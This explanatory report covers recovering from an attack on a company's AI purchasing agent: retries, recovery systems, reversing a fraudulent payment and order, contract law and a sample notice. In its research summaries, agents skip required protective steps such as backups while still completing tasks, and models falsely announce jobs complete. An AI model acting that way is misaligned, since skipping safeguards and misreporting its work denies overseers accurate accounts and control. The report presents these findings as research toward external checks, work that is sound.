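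The agent can safely send the request again if the bank supports idempotency keys, which are labels that let the bank recognise a second copy of a request and ignore it. But the agent has to reuse the original key before it expires. Asking the bank whether the payment exists is not always enough, because at 09:10 the bank may correctly report that it has no such payment while the first request is still on its way. If the agent then pays again with a new key, €6,000 could leave the account. The agent should wait until the bank's time limit for processing the first request has passed, then check again.

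Two fairly small AI models each worked through 29 simulated situations, which gave 58 comparisons. In every run, separate software blocked actions that could do damage. The models reached a provably safe completion in 9 of the 58 cases when they had only the evidence, and in 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step. The recommendations also cut the models' false announcements that the job was complete from 218 to 76.

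In a separate test without language models, hand-written rules completed 28 of 37 cases, as many as the planning program. A company could therefore probably get most of the benefit from a good set of rules. The researchers also gave the planner a list of every way each simulated service could behave, an advantage it would lack in practice because no company has such a list for its bank.

When no next step is safe, Zhu and colleagues recommend that the agent hand over to a person, with a note of what has definitely happened, what remains uncertain, what is still owed, and which actions the person may take.

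### Asking other organisations to repair their own records

The effects of a false order can spread well beyond the company that sent it. In slides on Aire, their recovery system, Chandra and colleagues give the example of an online shop that connects to other firms' services for accounting, electronic signatures and billing. One false sale could leave entries in all of them, and the shop can't edit any of those records itself.

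Retro repairs a single Linux computer by rerunning its past actions, so its repair would stop at the shop's own machine. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) describes Aire, a system that carries repairs across several connected services, even when some are temporarily offline. An administrator only has to identify the past request that caused the problem to start the repair, according to the thesis *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), which covers Aire and two related systems.

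Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, including one modelled on a flaw in Facebook's login system. Running it on one existing web application took 19–30% more processor time and 6–9 KB of storage per request. That overhead is modest for a purchasing system, where one missed order can cost thousands of euros.

If the company, the supplier and the freight firm all ran Aire, they could remove the false order from their records without cancelling each entry by hand. But each firm would have to install it first. The supplier would also need a good reason to trust a repair request from a company that an attacker controlled the day before, because a thief could use a fake request to erase genuine orders. Aire also repairs only records, so it could not undo the cutting of the metal.

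### Damage done during recovery

If staff restored the whole agent from a backup made before Monday at 22:00, it would lose its record of every payment since then and could pay the same bills again. The bank might not recognise the duplicates, because an agent repeating a task often produces a slightly different request, which the receiving service treats as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem and a related one, in which a restored agent regains authority it should no longer have.

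ACRFence, one system the paper covers, logs irreversible actions and consults the log after a restore. This prevents some duplicates, but someone still has to check the agent's records against the bank's. The paper finds that none of the recovery systems it compares removes the need for this check.

An agent may also skip a safeguard while trying to finish a task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave seven models tasks with a required protective step, such as making a backup before changing a file. When that step was temporarily unavailable, the agents continued without it in 41 of 249 runs. When failures occurred at random, they did so in 9 of 247. The agent still completed its task in 39 of these 50 runs, so checking only the result would not have revealed the missing safeguard.

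Recovery is only part of this problem, since the agents also skipped protection in about a third of runs where nothing failed. The remedy in both situations was separate software that checked the required protections before each sensitive action. In a further experiment, the researchers saw 97 unprotected actions without this software and none in 576 planned runs with it.

Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when permission changes between planning a recovery and carrying it out. A version that checked the current permission before each action rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated permission, while a version that relied on the earlier approval rejected none. The researchers scripted these operations, so the result shows that the check works but not how often agents would need it.

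A failed check should therefore stop the company's payment. If the vendor's line is busy when staff call to confirm the old account number, the agent should not pay the invoice, even if the rest of the recovery is complete.

Little research covers a case like the company's. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey of always-on agents offered any form of rollback. Some of those 27 only restore an agent's own records or undo a half-finished workflow, so even fewer reverse effects outside the agent. They found no benchmark that tests whether an agent can reverse an outside action after the authority behind it has lapsed. The results for SagaLLM and RAC come from failed bookings and changed schedules, and it is uncertain how well they carry over to an attack.

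### Reversing the €7,000 payment

The company should handle this payment in five steps:

1. **Find out where the money is.** If the payment is still pending, the bank may be able to cancel it. Here it has already gone through.
2. **Ask for it back.** A director with authority over the account asks the bank to recall the payment, and the bank passes the request to the thief's bank. This is separate from any legal right to a refund from the company's own bank.
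3. **Restore the vendor's old account number,** if the clean-up of the agent's memory has not already done so.
4. **Pay the vendor.** This needs a new approval that names the correct account. Staff should not simply tell the agent to repeat the failed payment, because its saved request may still contain the false number.
5. **Correct the accounts.** Staff add entries for the recall and the second payment without deleting the disputed one.

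The fourth step shouldn't wait for the second, since the vendor has done nothing wrong and a recall can take weeks. Suppose the thief's bank finds €4,600 still in the account and returns it. The company's records would then show:

| Entry | Money out | Money back |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the false account | €7,000 | |
| Amount recalled | | €4,600 |
| Payment to the vendor | €7,000 | |
| Total | €14,000 | €4,600 |

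The company has spent €9,400 to settle a €7,000 bill. The agent has no compensating action it could run to recover the missing €2,400, so getting it back depends on the law or on finding the thief. The vendor also received its money late and may charge interest.

### Reversing the motor order

The attacker's order led to a freight booking and a scheduled deposit. A saga would delete the deposit, cancel the freight and then cancel the order.

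The supplier should still pause work first, because a two-hour wait for the freight company would add €200 to the supplier's costs at €100 an hour. Pausing doesn't affect anything that depends on the order, so staff can then undo the steps in reverse order as usual.

The deposit is easy to remove because the company blocked it before the agent paid. The freight company may charge a cancellation fee, say €80. The order is cancelled last. Neither the freight cancellation nor the order cancellation is complete until the firm receiving it confirms it.

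None of this recovers the €2,500 that the supplier had already spent. If the supplier can use €600 worth of the cut metal for another customer, its loss falls to €1,900. The company could pay that amount, but this would only move the loss from one firm to the other, because the factory would still have spent two days making parts for motors that nobody ordered.

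## Telling counterparties that a commitment will not be kept

The supplier can't see that the company has removed the motor order from its records, so someone has to tell it. The wording matters because flatly rejecting an order that turns out to bind the company is itself a breach. But if the company stays silent while it decides, a court may later refuse to let it deny the order.

### Rejecting an order that turns out to bind

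In the United States, section 2-610 of the Uniform Commercial Code applies when a party to a sale of goods repudiates the contract before that party's performance is due (New York State Senate, *Anticipatory Repudiation*, 2014). If the repudiation substantially reduces the contract's value to the other party, that party may wait a commercially reasonable time for a change of mind or go straight to its remedies for breach. It may also stop its own work.

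Suppose the two companies signed an agreement years ago that makes any order from the manager's address binding, but nobody remembers it on Wednesday. A director writes to the supplier that the company never placed the order and will not pay. The supplier could claim about €4,500 for its expenses and lost profit. The director's honest belief would probably not protect the company. The Ohio Court of Appeals' *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc* (2026) repeats a definition of breach that includes refusing to recognise that a contract exists.

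A party can repudiate only a contract that exists, a rule the federal court for the District of New Hampshire applied to a disputed lease extension. Rejecting the motor order is therefore safe only if the order never bound the company, so staff should look for earlier agreements before anyone writes to the supplier.

Under section 2-611, reproduced in Public.Law's *Retraction of Anticipatory Repudiation*, a company can take back a mistaken rejection until its next performance is due, unless the other side has cancelled, materially changed its position or shown that it considers the rejection final. The deposit for the motors is due on Thursday, so if staff find the old agreement on Wednesday evening, the company can still withdraw its rejection unless the supplier has, for example, already sold the metal to someone else.

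### Greenwood v Martins Bank

The best-known English case on silence after a forgery is the House of Lords' *Greenwood v Martins Bank Ltd* (1932). Greenwood let his wife keep his cheque book, and between November 1928 and October 1929 she forged his signature on 44 cheques worth £410 6s. When he asked her for a cheque to withdraw £20, she told him the account was empty because she had spent the money on her sister's lawsuit. She begged him not to tell the bank until the lawsuit was over. He agreed, partly for her sake and partly because he hoped the lawsuit would bring the money back.

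Eight months later Greenwood discovered that there was no lawsuit and told his wife he was going to the bank. She killed herself that evening. He then sued the bank for the £410 6s.

Greenwood began with a strong case. A forged cheque gives a bank no authority to pay, and the trial judge found that the bank's staff had been careless. The bank could not rely on ratification, because a forger does not claim to sign as an agent. Greenwood's silence had not caused the payments, since all the forgeries came before he knew of any.

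Greenwood still lost the full £410 6s. The Court of Appeal's *Greenwood v. Martins Bank* (1931), which the Lords upheld, explains that a customer who learns of forged cheques must tell the bank. When Greenwood learned of them, the bank could have sued his wife and held him liable too, but that claim ended when she died. Because his silence had deprived the bank of the claim, he could no longer argue that the signatures were forgeries. One of the judges, Lord Justice Scrutton, doubted that the lost claim had been worth much.

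Under Lord Tomlin's test for estoppel, as quoted in a summary of *Greenwood v Martins Bank Ltd*, one party must make a representation that it intends the other to act on, and the other must act or fail to act because of it and suffer a loss as a result. Silence counts as a representation only if it is deliberate and the silent party had a duty to speak.

A short delay in reporting a forged signature does not stop a person from denying it if the delay harms nobody. The Court of Appeal contrasted Greenwood with M'Kenzie, who in an earlier Scottish case waited about a fortnight before telling a bank that his signature on a bill was forged. The House of Lords let M'Kenzie deny the signature because the bank had not lent more money or lost any remedy in the meantime.

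The company probably has a duty to speak to the supplier too, even though the supplier is not its bank. In the Hong Kong case *Tang Chi Kin v Tang Fong Chuen*, reported on vLex, a lawyer cited a standard legal work for the rule that a person has this duty whenever they know that someone else is acting on a mistaken belief about authority the person has given.

An English case about the sale of a house is closer to the motor order. isurv's *Spiro v Lintern* describes an owner whose wife had arranged the sale without his authority. He said nothing while the buyer paid an architect and a builder to deal with damp, and the Court of Appeal did not let him deny the contract afterwards.

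If the company waits from Wednesday morning to Thursday morning to tell the supplier, the supplier may work another eight hours at €100 an hour. Under the US rule of estoppel, the company might owe the extra €800. An English court could go further, as in *Spiro*, and hold the company to the whole €12,000 order.

A German account holder fared better in the motorcycle case before the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht in Bremen. The seller's lawyer set him a deadline to say whether he would go through with the purchase, and he did not reply at first. He still won, but by then he had already told the seller that the bid was not his.

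### Pausing without repudiating

Until the company knows whether the order binds it, the safest course is to pause, tell the supplier promptly, and ask for time or evidence. An Illinois appellate court explained that a party does not repudiate a contract merely by expressing doubt about whether it will perform or by asking to change the terms. But according to the official comment on section 2-610, published by the D.C. Council, a party does repudiate if it will perform only on conditions that go beyond the contract.

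The company can write, "We are checking whether we placed this order and will call you by 17:00." It can also ask whether the supplier would accept a smaller order. But if the original order binds the company, insisting on the smaller one would be a repudiation.

The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Right to adequate assurance of performance* sets out section 2-609 of the UCC, which lets a party with reasonable grounds to doubt the other side's performance demand adequate assurance in writing. Until it receives that assurance, the party may suspend its own performance if that is commercially reasonable, except where it has already received what it agreed to pay for. The other side repudiates the contract if it does not respond adequately within a reasonable time, at most 30 days.

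This section helps the supplier more than the company. According to the official comment, also published by the D.C. Council, even false rumours can justify a demand. In one of its examples, a seller heard untrue reports that a buyer was short of money, and the buyer had also stopped taking the discount for early payment. A supplier that learns its customer's purchasing account has been hacked would have at least as good a reason to stop cutting metal and ask whether the customer will pay.

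The company, by contrast, doubts whether it ever agreed to buy the motors, not whether the supplier will deliver them. Section 2-609 does not cover that doubt, so it does not entitle the company to hold back Thursday's €4,000 deposit. If the order turns out to be binding, waiting could make the payment late, though a day's delay with an explanation would probably do little harm.

The company could use section 2-609 if it had reason to doubt the supplier, for example if an attacker also seemed to control the supplier's mailbox. Even then, the company should ask only for what it needs. According to the Kansas comment, an unreasonable demand can itself be a breach, and a party already in breach cannot use the section.

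### How US courts allocate losses from hacked email

When a hacker has disappeared with the money, US courts often ask which of the two innocent parties could best have prevented the loss. In the Sixth Circuit case *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer sold 20 Ford Explorers to another for about $736,000. A hacker had broken into the email account of the seller's sales manager. When the buyer offered to pay by cheque, the hacker replied from the manager's real address and asked for a wire transfer to an account in Texas. The buyer paid and collected the cars.

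The trial judge ordered the buyer to pay again because the seller had never received the money. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed because each dealer had evidence that the other was at fault. A trial had to determine which dealer had been in the better position to prevent the fraud and how much responsibility each had.

The opinion also describes *Bile v. RREMC*, a 2016 Virginia case that shows the risk of staying silent. A lawyer received an email, supposedly from his client, asking him to send a $63,000 settlement to a London bank account. He called the client, learned that the email was fake, and deleted it without warning the other side's lawyers. Two days later the hacker sent them the same request from the lawyer's real address, and they paid. The court held that they did not have to pay again, because the lawyer's failure to warn them had substantially contributed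 to the loss.

More often, the whole loss falls on a payer who did not call to check:

- In the Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025), a concrete company sent $267,658.50 in cheques to a new payee in Florida. The company it meant to pay had poor email security, but nobody proved that this contributed to the fraud. A phone call had exposed a similar attempt only two months before the false request arrived.
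- In the Fifth Circuit's *Progressive Laboratories v. Living Fuel* (2026), a hacker used a seller's email account to redirect $130,159.35. The buyer bore the loss because it had overlooked spelling mistakes and an account labelled as a hedge fund.
- In *Yangtze*, a buyer sent money to an account in the name of a woman it had never dealt with. The Ohio Court of Appeals held that it should at least have called the seller, but left open whether Ohio should adopt the "best position" rule at all.

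These cases all concern real debts, so they apply only by analogy to an order the company never placed. A 1945 Ohio case, which the Sixth Circuit also discusses, is closer. A company closed its car park for the day and blocked the entrance with a log. A 17-year-old posed as the attendant, took a customer's keys and crashed her car. The court held that the company's carelessness could prevent it from denying that he was its attendant, if the customer had been reasonably careful. Later Ohio courts have not applied this rule consistently.

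An ordinary negligence claim may be harder to win. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Firm Escapes Negligence Lawsuit Over Fraudster Theft* (2025) reports that a client lost such a claim against an accounting firm that had sent more than $100,000 of the client's money to a fraudster. The court found that the firm owed the client no duty of care beyond their contract.

Before 09:00 on Wednesday, either firm might have stopped the fraud over the motors. From then until the supplier has received and checked a warning, the company is clearly better placed to prevent further loss.

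### What a safe notice contains

A notice should include six things:

1. **The commitment.** The order's number, date and amount let the supplier stop the right job without delaying genuine ones.
2. **The dates of the compromise.** The company should give both the known start and the earliest possible one, so that the supplier can check other messages from that period.
3. **What the company disputes.** "We do not believe we placed this order" is safer than "this order is void" while staff are still checking.
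4. **What the company admits.** It can confirm that the order came from its real address without accepting that the order was its own.
5. **A named contact and a time for the next update.**
6. **A way to check that the notice is real,** using contact details the supplier already had.

The supplier may also suspect that the company is inventing a hack to escape a bad deal. Offering to share a police report number or the relevant login record would help.

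The company should tailor its notice to each counterparty. It can tell the customer that its system sent the refund email and that it is checking whether a refund is due. Saying that the email was not from the company would be misleading, because the company's agent did send it. The vendor needs to know that its invoice is still unpaid and that the money is coming. The other party to the €3,000 renewal may hear about the attack from someone else and worry, so a short call to say that the renewal stands is worthwhile.

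### Who should send it

The notice should come from someone who never lost authority or whose authority the company has restored, such as a director. That person should call first and then confirm in writing. Email alone is risky because the supplier's reply might never arrive. In *Beau Townsend*, the hacker set up rules that moved the buyer's emails to the sales manager's deleted items and copied them to another account. The seller changed the password after another dealer reported suspicious payment instructions, but did not check the rules until four days later. The company should check for such rules before it relies on email.

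Even an agent that is working correctly is a poor choice to send the notice. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current technical protocols can show that a system authorised an agent to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it the legal authority to do so. The supplier would therefore not know whether anyone at the company had approved the notice. The agent might also make things worse with a careless sentence, because the supplier may still reasonably believe that it speaks for the company.

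An agent can properly do three things by itself if it notices something wrong:

- **Pause** its own payments and messages on the suspect commitment.
- **Preserve** the order, the messages and the logs.
- **Alert** a person at the company.

People can easily reverse a pause, but a supplier may act on a rejection before anyone can withdraw it. The alert should go to at least two people by different routes, in case the attacker controls one of them.

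If no human is available, the operator could also let the agent send the counterparty a fixed message saying that the order is under review and that a named person will call. The agent should not deny the order, admit fault or offer money.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Cost for the motors | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perform | The order binds the company, or the company wants the motors on exactly these terms | €12,000 | The company accepts all of the attacker's terms |
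| Pause | Staff don't yet know whether the order binds the company | Little, if it lasts only hours | A payment is late if the order binds |
| Agree afresh | The company needs some motors, but not this order | For example, €6,000 for half as many | The supplier treats the talks as acceptance of the old order |
| Disavow without offering costs | The attacker placed the order and no earlier agreement makes it binding | Nothing at first, but about €4,500 if the company is wrong | A lawsuit or the loss of a good supplier |
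| Disavow and offer costs | The same, but the company was careless or wants to keep the supplier | €1,900, if the supplier can reuse €600 of metal | The supplier treats the offer as an admission |

The company can reduce the last risk by stating that the offer is not an admission that it owes the money. If it agrees on a new order instead, the new contract should state that the company does not approve the old one.

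### The notice to the motor supplier

A director calls the supplier on Wednesday morning and then sends this notice:

> Please pause work on the €12,000 motor order you received on Monday night. It came from our real address, but we do not believe anyone at our company placed it. Someone took control of our purchasing manager's account by Monday at 22:00, possibly as early as Friday at 17:00, and we regained control today at 09:00. We are still checking, so we are neither confirming nor cancelling the order yet. Please keep the order email, any parts you have made and a record of your costs. I will call you by 17:00 today. To check that this notice is genuine, please call our main number from an order you received last year and ask for me. Please do not use contact details from any message sent since Friday.

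By the afternoon, staff have confirmed that the attacker placed the order and have found no agreement that makes it binding. The director calls again as promised and follows up in writing: "We did not place or authorise Monday's order and will not go ahead with it. We offer €1,900 towards the costs you could not recover, without accepting that we owe this money."
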